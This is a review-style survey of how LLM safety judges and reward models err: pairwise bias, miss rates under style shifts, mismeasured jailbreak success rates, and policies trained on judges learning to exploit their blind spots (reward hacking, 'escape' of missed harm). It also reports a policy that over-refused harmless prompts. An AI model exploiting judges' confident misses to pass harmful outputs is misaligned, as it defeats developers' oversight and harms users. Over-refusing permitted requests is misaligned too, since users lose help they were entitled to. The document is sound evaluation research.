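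Reward models built from pretrained language models also often favour an answer because of its position in the comparison, as Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) found in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*. They trained on both orders of every pair, with a penalty for inconsistent judgments, but accuracy on one test set was still 74.4% in one order and 70.5% in the other. They therefore average the probabilities from both orders. For example, if a model gives the first of two identical texts a 60% chance of being better, each text gets 60% in one order and 40% in the other, which average to 50%.

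A single ranking also usually combines helpfulness with harmlessness, a limitation that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls "scalar collapse". Suppose the reward is helpfulness minus harm. A refusal that scores 0 on both gets a reward of 0, while a dangerous answer that scores 3 for helpfulness and 2 for harm gets 1 and ranks higher. Even when the safer answer ranks higher, that could be entirely because it is better written. The guide suggests separate scores for helpfulness and safety, so that a developer can see which produced the result.

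### The case for comparisons: AdvGame

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov et al., 2026) makes the strongest experimental case for pairwise judging in safety training. Its method, AdvGame, trains separate attacker and defender models. It starts from requests that a public dataset labels as harmful or harmless. The attacker rewrites each request in two ways, and the defender answers each version twice.

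One language model serves as all the judges, with different instructions for each role. The faithfulness judge reads a single rewritten request and decides whether it keeps the original intent. The compliance judge picks the more helpful and direct of two answers. The deflection judge picks the answer that better avoids what the user asked for while offering safe, related information. The defender learns from the compliance judge on harmless requests and from the deflection judge on harmful ones, so neither judge has to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness in the same comparison.

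In AdvGame, the attacker tries to make the defender comply with harmful requests and deflect harmless ones. Its reward isn't simply the opposite of the defender's, as it would be in a zero-sum game. Paulus and colleagues argue that a zero-sum attacker could win too easily by making the defender produce gibberish, which neither complies nor deflects. The table shows the difference for a harmful request.

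| Defender's answer | Good for the defender? | Good for a zero-sum attacker? | Good for AdvGame's attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflection | yes | no | no |
| Compliance | no | yes | yes |
| Gibberish | no | yes | no |

Paulus and colleagues chose pairwise judges because they believe, citing earlier work, that language models are better at choosing between two answers than at scoring them accurately. They add that safety scores are hard to verify and inconsistent across contexts, which makes the scores easier for a policy to exploit.

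To test this, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 defender with a judge that scored each answer separately. The higher-scoring answer counted as the winner, so the rest of the training stayed the same. The table gives a score for general helpfulness and attack success rates on three benchmarks, where GPT-4o decided which answers were harmful.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard (higher is better) |
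|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 55.5 |
| AdvGame with pairwise judge | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| Judge scores answers separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
| No averaging of model weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |

Attacks succeeded two to nearly four times as often against the defender trained with separate scores. That defender's rewards had looked better during training, but they came from its own judge. Paulus and colleagues interpret this as a sign of reward hacking. They saw a similar pattern when they replaced the 32-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one, which gave higher rewards.

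The result depends on the training method. In the last row of the table, the two models generated training examples with their latest weights instead of a running average, which did more damage than changing the judge. When Paulus and colleagues used GRPO in place of their DPO-based method, a pairwise judge again improved safety but noticeably reduced helpfulness. They therefore kept separate scores for their main GRPO results, and they do not claim that pairwise judging is always better.

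Under the published sample instructions, the pairwise judge sees both answers together, writes out its reasoning, and gives each answer its own score from 0 to 10, so it does more than choose between them. The experiment therefore mostly tests whether scoring two answers side by side helps. The instructions also allow a score of 6 or 7 for an answer that leaks minor operational details, so an answer can win a comparison without being safe.

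AdvGame still relies on absolute judgments in two places. The dataset supplies the labels for the original requests, and the faithfulness judge assesses each rewritten request separately. A fixed model that follows written instructions does all the judging, so the results don't directly show whether a pairwise reward model stays reliable when it is trained alongside the defender.

### The case against: distracting features

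Tripathi and colleagues found that judges are easier to mislead when they compare two answers than when they score each one separately. They recorded which answer each judge preferred in pairs from MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its content. On average, the rewrites reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts but only 9% of verdicts based on separate scores from 1 to 7.

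In another test, they used answers that all followed the same formatting instructions correctly, so the right verdict was a tie.

| Judge | Reversed verdicts, pairwise | Reversed verdicts, separate scores | Ties on equal answers, pairwise | Ties on equal answers, separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
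| Qwen2.5, 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

The pairwise judges could declare a tie but rarely did, and larger judges were not consistently harder to distract.

A low rate of reversals does not prove that a judge is accurate, since a judge that gave every answer a 5 would never reverse a verdict. Tripathi and colleagues therefore also compared answers that followed all three formatting instructions, which a program could check, with answers that broke at least one. When they made the worse answer more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions. Accuracy hardly changed when the judge scored each answer separately.

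These experiments concern formatting and general quality, so they don't establish how often a confident tone would make a harmful answer beat a safe one. Unlike AdvGame's judge, the judges in these experiments gave their verdicts without first writing out their reasoning. Tripathi and colleagues also measured verdicts, while Paulus and colleagues measured the policy that the verdicts produced.

Both results could well be right, and ties may be part of the reason. A judge that scores answers separately may give two similar answers the same score, so a DPO-style method learns nothing from that pair. A pairwise judge nearly always picks a winner, so it provides more training signal, but some of that signal reflects style. Neither team tested this explanation.

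### Comparing every answer with an anchor

Xu and colleagues at ByteDance propose a compromise in which each training prompt has one fixed answer, the anchor. The reward for a new answer is the probability that it beats the anchor, averaged over both orders of presentation. The offset c(x) still cancels, but the reward now has a definite meaning on every prompt, since 0.5 means the new answer is about as good as the anchor.

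That meaning is only as consistent as the anchors. Xu and colleagues had the starting policy write several answers to each prompt, then used a scalar reward model to choose one as the anchor. In the table, the score is the trained policy's average on an internal test of general abilities.

| Anchor | Score |
|---|---|
| A single random answer | 39.2 |
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
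| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

Using the worst of five answers worked better than using a random one. Xu and colleagues explain that a random answer may be excellent on one prompt and poor on another, so the same probability of beating it means different things. This variation across prompts is a milder form of the c(x) problem. The worst of five is more consistent because it is usually mediocre. Results declined beyond 30 candidates, which they attribute to the scalar reward model's highest scores becoming less trustworthy.

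A 70-billion-parameter policy trained on anchored comparisons averaged 52.3 on another internal test, compared with 50.9 for ordinary PPO. Most public benchmark results also improved, but none of the reported tests measures safety.

To judge safety by pairwise comparison, a developer would need anchors that people had checked and a judge that compared answers only by harmfulness. Nobody can prepare a separate anchor for every prompt users might send, but a standard refusal could serve for all of them. The judge would then have to decide whether an answer is about as harmless as a refusal. The correct verdict for a safe answer would often be a tie, which the pairwise judges in Tripathi and colleagues' tests almost never gave.

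### Which safety tasks suit a pairwise judge

A pairwise judge is suited to choosing among answers to one prompt, as long as at least one of them is safe. It is also suited to training, because DPO uses only preferences and GRPO subtracts the average reward for each prompt, which removes the prompt-only offset c(x). Even comparing two harmful answers can make the policy safer, provided that the policy sometimes writes something better. But the policy can still learn to write in the confident or elaborate style that the judge prefers.

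Blocking an answer and certifying a policy for release both require an absolute judgment of safety. Suppose an old policy answers every harmful request with detailed instructions, and a new one gives slightly vaguer instructions each time. The new policy could win every safety comparison and still have an attack success rate of 100%.

Co-training makes a threshold even harder to maintain. The Bradley-Terry loss does not keep c(x) constant between updates, so a threshold that separated safe from harmful answers before an update may fail afterwards, even if preference accuracy has not changed. A developer using a co-trained pairwise model as a filter would have to check the threshold after every update, using newly labelled answers from the current policy.

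## How often do safety judges err on outputs unlike those they were tested on?

A safety judge that labels outputs one at a time can err in two ways. It can pass a harmful output as safe, which is a false negative or miss, or flag a safe output as harmful, which is a false positive. The miss rate is the share of harmful outputs that the judge passes, and the false positive rate is the share of safe outputs that it flags. If a share p of all outputs is harmful, then

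accuracy = p · (1 − miss rate) + (1 − p) · (1 − false positive rate)

Accuracy therefore depends on the mix of outputs as well as on the judge.

### How rare harm hides a high miss rate

Suppose a judge misses 60% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. The table shows its results on three different mixes.

| Share of outputs that are harmful | Accuracy | Share of flagged outputs that are harmful |
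|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69.5% | 98% |
| 17% | 89.0% | 89% |
| 1% | 98.4% | 29% |

When 1% of outputs are harmful, this judge has high accuracy although it misses most of the harmful ones. A judge that passed every output would score even higher, at 99%. Across six published English test sets in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), the harmful share ranges from 17% in WildGuardTest to 57% in BeaverTails, so a judge's accuracy on one set is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, or in a product where harmful answers are much rarer.

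In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to judge whether attacks had obtained dangerous answers about weapons or hacking. The model scored each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and an attack counted as successful only if all three scores were high enough. Its verdicts matched people's on 89.0% of 600 answers. It wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless answers, but it missed 23.6% of the harmful ones, and 33% of those in biology.

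These rates imply that about 41% of the 600 answers were harmful and that roughly seven in eight of the judge's errors were misses. If only 1% had been harmful, the judge would have been 97.5% accurate with the same error rates. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their count of successful attacks may be too low. If the judge were used as a filter, the same misses would let harmful answers through to users.

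### A change of style

A judge's error rates can change with the way outputs are written, even when the mix of harmful and safe outputs stays the same. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open judges: WildGuard, Google's ShieldGemma, Meta's Llama Guard 3, and the HarmBench benchmark's classifier. They took 50 harmful and 50 safe outputs from JailbreakBench, a public dataset labeled by majority vote of three annotators.

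Another language model then rewrote each output as a bulleted list, a news report or a story, with instructions to keep the meaning. People labelled the rewritten outputs without seeing the old labels, and agreed with those labels 99 to 100% of the time. The safety judges were less consistent, especially on stories.

| Judge | Miss rate, original | Miss rate, story | False positive rate, original | False positive rate, story |
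|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

The HarmBench classifier's miss rate tripled, but its accuracy fell only from 83% to 75% because it also flagged fewer safe outputs. News style doubled the classifier's miss rate to 24%, and bulleted lists made little difference to any judge.

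The sample is small, so each harmful output accounts for two percentage points. The HarmBench classifier missed 12 more harmful outputs when they were written as stories than in their original form, which is unlikely to be due to chance. WildGuard missed only five more, so the increase in its misses is less certain. The stories were not written to deceive a judge. When Eiras and colleagues did try to deceive the judges, they could make WildGuard, the most accurate of the four on the original outputs, classify every harmful output as safe.

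### Judging the results of attacks

The human-labelled set in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much larger, with 6,642 outputs. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, both directly and through four automated attacks. A judge called StrongREJECT scored the outputs, and people then rated only those it had flagged as harmful. The scale ran from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance, with 3 or more counting as harmful. By that standard, only 1,437 of the flagged outputs, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs the wrong way round.)

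Safety judges can face three kinds of distribution shift. Attack shift occurs when an attack produces garbled or otherwise unusual text. Model shift occurs when a judge validated on one model's outputs has to assess another's. Data shift is a change in the subject of the outputs. Subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

The safety judges Llama Guard 3, the HarmBench classifier, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge averaged less than 60% accuracy on a test of 2,746 outputs. The test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs for every pairing of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time.

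All three shifts affected accuracy, and they interacted. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 58% of answers to direct requests from Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, but 45% of those from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Outputs from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge overall. Accuracy also varied by subject, averaging 70% on the 41 requests that were easiest to judge.

No threshold would have let JailJudge separate the Llama model's harmful outputs from its harmless ones well. In random pairs of one harmful and one harmless output, it scored the harmful one higher only 48% to 64% of the time (its AUC), depending on the attack.

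These near-chance results come from an unusually hard set of outputs, because the StrongREJECT filter had already removed most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Suppose 1,000 attempts produce 900 refusals and other obvious failures, which a judge classifies with 99% accuracy, and 100 outputs like those in the study, which it classifies with 55% accuracy. Its overall accuracy would be 94.6%. A judge can therefore agree closely with people in an ordinary validation and still do little better than chance on outputs where the attack may have worked.

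The low share of truly harmful outputs among those StrongREJECT flagged doesn't prove that it is a poor judge, because that share also depends on how common harmful outputs are. If 1% of outputs are harmful and a judge catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 3% of the safe ones, only 23% of the flagged outputs are harmful. Some of the attacks produce thousands of outputs for each request, nearly all of them failures, so this effect could be large.

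### How firm are the human labels?

As with preference labels, disagreement between people limits how well any judge can score. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when two annotators agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Timm and colleagues had two annotators label a fifth of their sample and found a kappa of 0.80. If that fifth had the same mix as the whole sample, the annotators agreed on about 90% of answers, so by accuracy alone the judge, at 89%, was about as good as a second person.

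Even so, that comparison may overstate the judge's accuracy. Timm and colleagues had people recheck every answer where the judge and label differed, without showing them the earlier verdicts, and corrected some labels. This removes mistakes, but because they rechecked only disagreements, the corrections could only move the labels closer to the judge's verdicts. The annotators also lacked expertise in biology or chemistry, though they had experience testing models for misuse.

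For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and paid outside annotators, who first had to pass a short quiz, to label the rest. They checked 90 of the outside assignments and agreed with the annotators 95% of the time on whether an output was harmful. An error rate of 5% across all labels could not explain judges that score close to 50%. Even in the worst case, where every error is a harmless output labelled harmful, about 23% of the "harmful" labels would be false and a perfect judge would still score about 88% on the balanced set.

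Differing definitions of harm are a more serious concern. The annotators counted partial compliance as harmful, even with many caveats, as well as instructions that would fail in practice. A judge built to detect usable instructions would label such outputs differently even if it applied its own definition correctly.

### What the errors do to published attack success rates

An attack success rate includes the judge's false positives and leaves out its misses. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, writes the expected result as

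measured rate = (1 − miss rate) · α + false positive rate · (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate. In the paper's example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge misses 10% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 30% of safe ones from the first system, but misses 24% and wrongly flags 16% from the second. The second system looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

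False positives are a bigger problem when an attack makes many attempts and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that people also found harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction.

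The correction can only lower a success rate, because it removes false positives but doesn't add back the harmful outputs the judge missed. For the judge used by Timm and colleagues, misses were the larger problem. Its error rates would turn a true success rate of 41% into a measured one of about 33%. Judges can evidently err strongly in either direction, so a published success rate should be accompanied by the judge's false positive rate and its miss rate.

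*Coin Flip* also recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request before declaring that an attack has succeeded. If 22% of flagged outputs are harmful and the judge's errors are independent, a group of five flagged outputs contains at least one harmful output 71% of the time. In practice, a judge may make the same error on all five.

### Newer judges and more favourable results

In several 2026 studies, judges agreed with people much more often. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), one of the researchers labelled 624 answers without seeing the verdicts of the judge, DeepSeek-V3.2. The judge matched the researcher's labels on 98.6% of them, missed 0.8% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the safe ones. All the answers were one model's responses to two well-known kinds of attack, so this is strong evidence about a narrow set of outputs.

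In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 93% of 200 answers, compared with 84.5% for the guard classifier Llama Guard 2. In *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the majority of three annotators on 91.7% of 375 answers from models that read images as well as text. Its 31 errors were 12 false positives and 19 misses. These largely cancelled out, so the attack success rate it measured was 62.1%, compared with 64.0% by the human labels.

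*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judging methods on two human-labelled sets. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and checks how fully the answer addresses each. It was right 92.3% of the time on a set that included refusals and 95.2% on one that excluded them. The HarmBench classifier was right 88.3% of the time on the first set. Three annotators had labelled that set, and their agreement was 0.823 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa.

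The mix of harmful and harmless answers also affects accuracy on the second set. Only 73 of its 330 answers were harmful, so a judge that passed everything would be right 78% of the time. The JailbreakBench judge had the weakest result, with 85.5% accuracy. Mu's figures imply that it missed 18 of the 73 harmful answers and that 30 of the 85 answers it flagged were harmless.

A likely explanation for the near-chance results in *A Coin Flip for Safety* is that every output in its set had already triggered one judge, so the harmless ones were mostly that judge's mistakes, and other judges tend to make similar ones. The exclusion of refusals cannot by itself explain the results, since Mu's second set also excludes them and has the same 22% share of harmful answers. The age of the judges cannot fully explain them either. The HarmBench classifier dates from 2024, yet it came third of six on Mu's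 second set, and in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) it agreed with people on 82% of a sample that deliberately included doubtful cases. None of these studies tested a frontier model on the *Coin Flip* outputs, so a current one might do much better there.

The performance of newer guard classifiers still varies widely from one dataset to another. *RealGuard* (2026) reports 76% accuracy for Llama Guard 4 over five sets of answers, but the classifier caught only 52.5% of the harmful ones. In its strict setting, the 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 92 on answers to XSTest prompts and 71 on SafeRLHF. The share of harmful answers is about three times as high in SafeRLHF, which would normally raise F1, so it does not explain the lower score. SafeRLHF's answers may be harder to judge, or its labellers may have defined harm differently.

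Published scores can also be slightly too optimistic because developers sometimes choose a separate threshold for each benchmark, while a guard in use has to apply one threshold to all requests. Separate thresholds raised average F1 by about three points in the tests for *HaloGuard 2.0*.

### Subject and language

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, examined the effect of subject matter more closely. They had six general-purpose models judge answers to two groups of requests, one on violence, crime and similar harms, and the other on automated decisions about people and advice in regulated fields such as finance. They then machine-translated the answers from English into five other languages and checked whether each judge's verdict changed.

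The safety verdicts of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed across languages with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80 for the first group of answers but 0.46 for the second. Four of the other judges showed the same pattern. The sixth, GPT-4o-mini, was perfectly consistent on the second group, but only because it gave every answer the same verdict in every language. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most answers in that group unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while other judges mostly accepted them.

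Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so they measured the judges' consistency, not their accuracy, and machine translation may have changed some meanings. But a judge that reverses its verdict on a faithful translation must be wrong about at least one version. The disagreement over financial advice seems to be more about what counts as safe, and a developer could reduce it by writing more specific instructions.

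Agreement between judges can also be high. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a study of harmful requests in Bengali, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the same 15,822 answers and found attack success rates of 53.6% and 50.0%, with a kappa of 0.787. They ranked the tested models almost identically, so the ranking is unlikely to come from the quirks of one judge. But two judges can make the same mistakes. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both missed the same nine of ten harmful outputs that another judge had confidently passed.

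### Measuring misses on new outputs

The Microsoft researchers recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each system and attack. Measuring false positives takes fairly little work, because people need only read what the judge flagged, but measuring misses takes a lot of work when harmful outputs are rare. To estimate a miss rate of about 10% to within five percentage points, a developer needs roughly 140 harmful outputs. If 1% of outputs are harmful, people would have to read about 14,000 randomly sampled outputs to find that many.

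A cheaper method is to sample flagged and passed outputs separately, as Timm and colleagues did for two of their four models. But the raw miss rate in such a sample can be far too low. Suppose people read 100 flagged outputs, of which 95 are harmful, and 100 passed outputs, of which 20 are harmful. In this sample, the judge missed 20 of 115 harmful outputs, or 17%. But if the judge passes nine outputs for every one it flags, there are 900 passed outputs for every 100 flagged, and about 180 of those 900 are harmful. The real miss rate is then 180 out of 275, or 65%.

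## Where do the remaining harmful outputs go when a safety judge is the reward?

When a safety judge supplies the training reward, a policy learns to stop writing harmful answers that the judge flags, but the reward does much less to discourage those that the judge rates as safe. The total number of harmful answers may therefore fall while the number that the judge misses stays the same or rises.

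### The amount and the share of missed harm

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers to harmful requests. Before training, 100 of the answers are harmful, and the judge rates 5 of those as safe with high confidence. The table shows two ways training might change these numbers.

| | Harmful answers | Confidently passed | Amount (out of all 1,000 answers) | Share (out of harmful answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
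| Before training | 100 | 5 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Concentration | 8 | 4 | 0.4% | 50% |
| Escape | 12 | 10 | 1.0% | 83% |

Total harm falls by about 90% in both cases, and the judge misses a much larger share of the remaining harmful answers. Under concentration, the policy writes slightly fewer harmful answers that the judge misses, and their share rises only because the other harmful answers decline faster. Under escape, the policy writes twice as many missed harmful answers as before. A developer would accept both outcomes based on total harm alone and reject both based on the missed share alone.

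The two measures are related by

amount = (harmful answers / all answers) × share

so the amount falls whenever total harm shrinks by a larger factor than the share grows. Under concentration, total harm shrinks 12.5-fold and the share grows tenfold. Under escape, total harm shrinks 8-fold and the share grows 17-fold.

### Six rewards for the same task

*Jev-as-a-Reward* introduces this distinction and tests it mainly with Jev, a commercial judge that answers a fixed question with a probability rather than text. According to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), Jev entered early access in September 2026, and its developer, TypeSafe, has not disclosed its architecture or training data. In one test, 4 of 510 labels changed when researchers resent identical requests.

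For each answer, Jev gives a probability p that the answer is harmful. Its confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, and the researchers counted a verdict as confident if this was at least 93%. A confident miss is therefore a harmful answer with p below about 0.07. Developers often save money by sending only a cheap judge's uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge, so the stronger judge never receives the confident misses.

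The researchers used GRPO to train two policies, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and compared six rewards. Harmful requests made up 40% of the prompts. The rest were borderline or ordinary requests, and the policies lost reward for refusing them.

| Judge | Reward on harmful requests | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1 − p | Both |
| Jev | 1 − p, with an extra reward for helpfulness on the other prompts | Both |
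| Jev | 1 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | Llama |
| Jev and GPT-4o-mini | 1 − p if Jev is confident, otherwise GPT-4o-mini's verdict as 0 or 1 | Both |
| GPT-4o-mini | Its verdict as 0 or 1 | Both |
| WildGuard | 1 − p | Llama |

The researchers ran each combination with two random seeds, and did three extra runs with the first reward on Llama, using weaker or stronger optimisation. Two reference judges, Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, classified which answers were harmful but never affected the reward. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "Controversial", for texts that may be safe or unsafe depending on the context or policy (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). The researchers counted these answers as safe to measure only clear harm.

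### What the judge missed before training

On WildGuardTest, Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 answers that people had labelled harmful, or 11.2%. It never confidently flagged a harmless one. Raising the confidence threshold to 99% cut the confident misses to 1.9%, but 63% of all answers would then have gone to the stronger judge, compared with 19% before.

A test like this can find a weakness but cannot predict whether a policy will exploit it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that, in experiments with judges of mathematics answers, the first error a policy exploited was the one with the highest product of two rates: how often the policy produced it and how often the judge accepted it. A judge's error rate on a fixed test set gives only the second rate.

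### Probability rewards led to concentration

The table compares the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299 for eight Llama runs, using Qwen3Guard's labels.

| Reward | Harmful answers | Amount confidently passed | Share confidently passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 14% → 18% |
| Same, second seed | 13.9% → 4.0% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 13% → 32% |
| Jev's probability plus helpfulness | 7.7% → 3.0% | 1.25% → 0.47% | 16% → 15% |
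| Same, second seed | 13.2% → 1.7% | 1.43% → 0.47% | 11% → 28% |
| Jev's verdict as 0 or 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 14% → 24% |
| Same, second seed | 19.5% → 12.4% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 10% → 30% |
| WildGuard's probability | 8.8% → 0.4% | 0.27% → 0.21% | 3% → 55% |
| Same, second seed | 10.1% → 0.6% | 0.16% → 0.21% | 2% → 33% |

The amount of passed harm fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability, with or without the helpfulness reward, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. By gpt-oss's labels, it fell in 10 of the 11. Passed harm still became more concentrated in most runs, making up a larger share of the remaining harm, because other harm fell by a larger percentage. In the second run in the table, for example, confident misses fell by a quarter and other harmful answers fell by 78%.

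Training on Jev's probability also made the policies safer on HarmBench, cutting the attack success rate from 28.7% for the original Llama model to 4.0% and 15.3% in the two runs. However, the policies became less helpful, winning 23% and 34% of comparisons with the original model on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions. Adding the helpfulness reward raised the win rates to 59% and 53% and lowered the attack success rates to 1.7% and 3.3%. With Qwen2.5, the same reward left the policy slightly less helpful than the original.

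A probability reward does not always work this well. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) also used a judge's probability as the reward, but for mathematics answers. The judges accepted more and more answers while accuracy on new problems stayed flat or fell, though more accurate judges were fooled less. The results may differ partly because a policy can almost always answer a harmful request safely by refusing, while a weak policy has no equally easy way to solve a mathematics problem.

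### Binary rewards led to escape

Turning Jev's probability into a reward of 0 or 1 reversed the result. Passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two Llama runs, both significant increases. The HarmBench attack success rate still fell, from 28.7% to 16.3% and 16.7%, so a developer relying on that benchmark would have seen only an improvement.

The way GRPO rescales rewards within a group may partly explain why the two rewards differ. Suppose the policy answers a harmful request eight times, with seven refusals and one harmful answer that Jev misses. Jev gives each refusal a 0.01 probability of being harmful and the harmful answer 0.03, so the probability reward is 0.99 for each refusal and 0.97 for the harmful answer. After rescaling, each refusal gets +0.4 and the harmful answer gets −2.6. The policy therefore learns to avoid the harmful answer, even though Jev gave it a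 97% probability of being safe. With the binary reward, all eight answers get 1, so the policy learns nothing from them.

The measurements fit this explanation. All eight rewards were identical for 92% of harmful requests under the binary reward, compared with 70 to 75% under the probability reward. But the probability reward can discourage a missed answer only if Jev gives it a slightly higher p than a refusal. If Jev gave the missed answer a lower p, training would favour that answer.

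A missing signal explains why misses would persist under the binary reward, but not why they became more common. The penalty for refusing other prompts may have contributed by making the policy less likely to refuse in general, while harmful requests provided little signal in favor of refusing. The researchers did not test this.

*Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) analyses the information that a pass/fail verdict loses. Cole assumes that the judge reaches each verdict by comparing a hidden score with a cutoff. If training multiplies every score's distance from the cutoff by the same positive factor, no verdict changes. A third grade adds a second cutoff. If the scores are normally distributed, any such rescaling then changes how often the grades occur. Cole therefore recommends at least three grades, such as 0, 0.5 and 1.

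Even with a continuous score, some problems would go undetected. If a policy learns a style that raises its scores on all criteria in the same proportions as real improvement would, the two can't be told apart from the scores alone. Cole demonstrated this with constructed examples, but a search of outputs from actual training runs found no change that was completely invisible. Adding a middle grade would also do little about confident misses, since an answer that a judge rates 97% likely to be safe would presumably still get the top grade.

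The evidence against binary rewards is limited. When the researchers split the prompts by subject, the increase was significant only for medical and mental-health requests, where it was 5.2 and 6.7 points. For other requests it was just over 1 point in each run. The change on health requests was not significant by gpt-oss's labels. The researchers tested Jev's binary reward only on Llama. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the binary verdicts, passed harm rose on Llama and fell on Qwen2.5, but none of those changes was significant.

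A binary safety reward can also lead a policy to refuse too often. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a 4-billion-parameter policy that earned 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled its output safe and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for refusing. Two other judges rated 99.7% and 100% of its answers safe, but without its reasoning mode it refused 96.6% of requests. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers all of them, the policy must have refused at least 135 of the harmless prompts. A reward that also scored helpfulness and penalised refusals cut the refusal rate to 5.3%. The two judges then disagreed more about safety, rating 86.5% and 98.1% of the answers safe.

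### When the reference judges disagree

With WildGuard's probability as the reward, training appeared to remove nearly all harmful answers by Qwen3Guard's labels. Their rate fell from 8.8% to 0.4% in the first run, and the amount of passed harm (harmful answers that WildGuard passed) hardly changed. By gpt-oss's labels, however, passed harm rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in that run and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other, though only the first increase was significant. In the later steps of the first run, gpt-oss labelled about 310 confidently passed answers harmful, and Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of those unsafe.

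The StrongREJECT benchmark gives some evidence that passed harm increased for gpt-oss, whose score for harmful compliance rose from 0.018 to 0.046 in one run and 0.031 in the other. But people did not label these answers, so the increase is not certain. The case does show the risk of relying on one reference judge, which can reveal escape only if it recognises the harm that the training judge misses.

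### Do judges share blind spots?

*Jev-as-a-Reward* reports that Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 15 of the 30 harmful answers that Jev had missed before training. If their errors were independent, the two judges would have shared about three such misses.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found a similar overlap outside safety. Rao and Callison-Burch had Jev and three language models grade essays, dialogues and other texts. Where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. The researchers caution that noisy human labels or unstated grading conventions could explain part of the overlap.

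More capable judges don't necessarily solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among more accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture. If the errors of n equally accurate judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges provide about as much information as

n / ( 1 + (n − 1) · ρ )

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten language model judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. With the same correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 1/0.21, or about 4.8.

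In the Jev study, two people labelled 200 answers from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used Jev's probability. Ten of the answers that Jev had confidently passed were harmful according to the final labels. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one. Taken at face value, this means even a frontier judge would have missed nearly all the harm that Jev missed.

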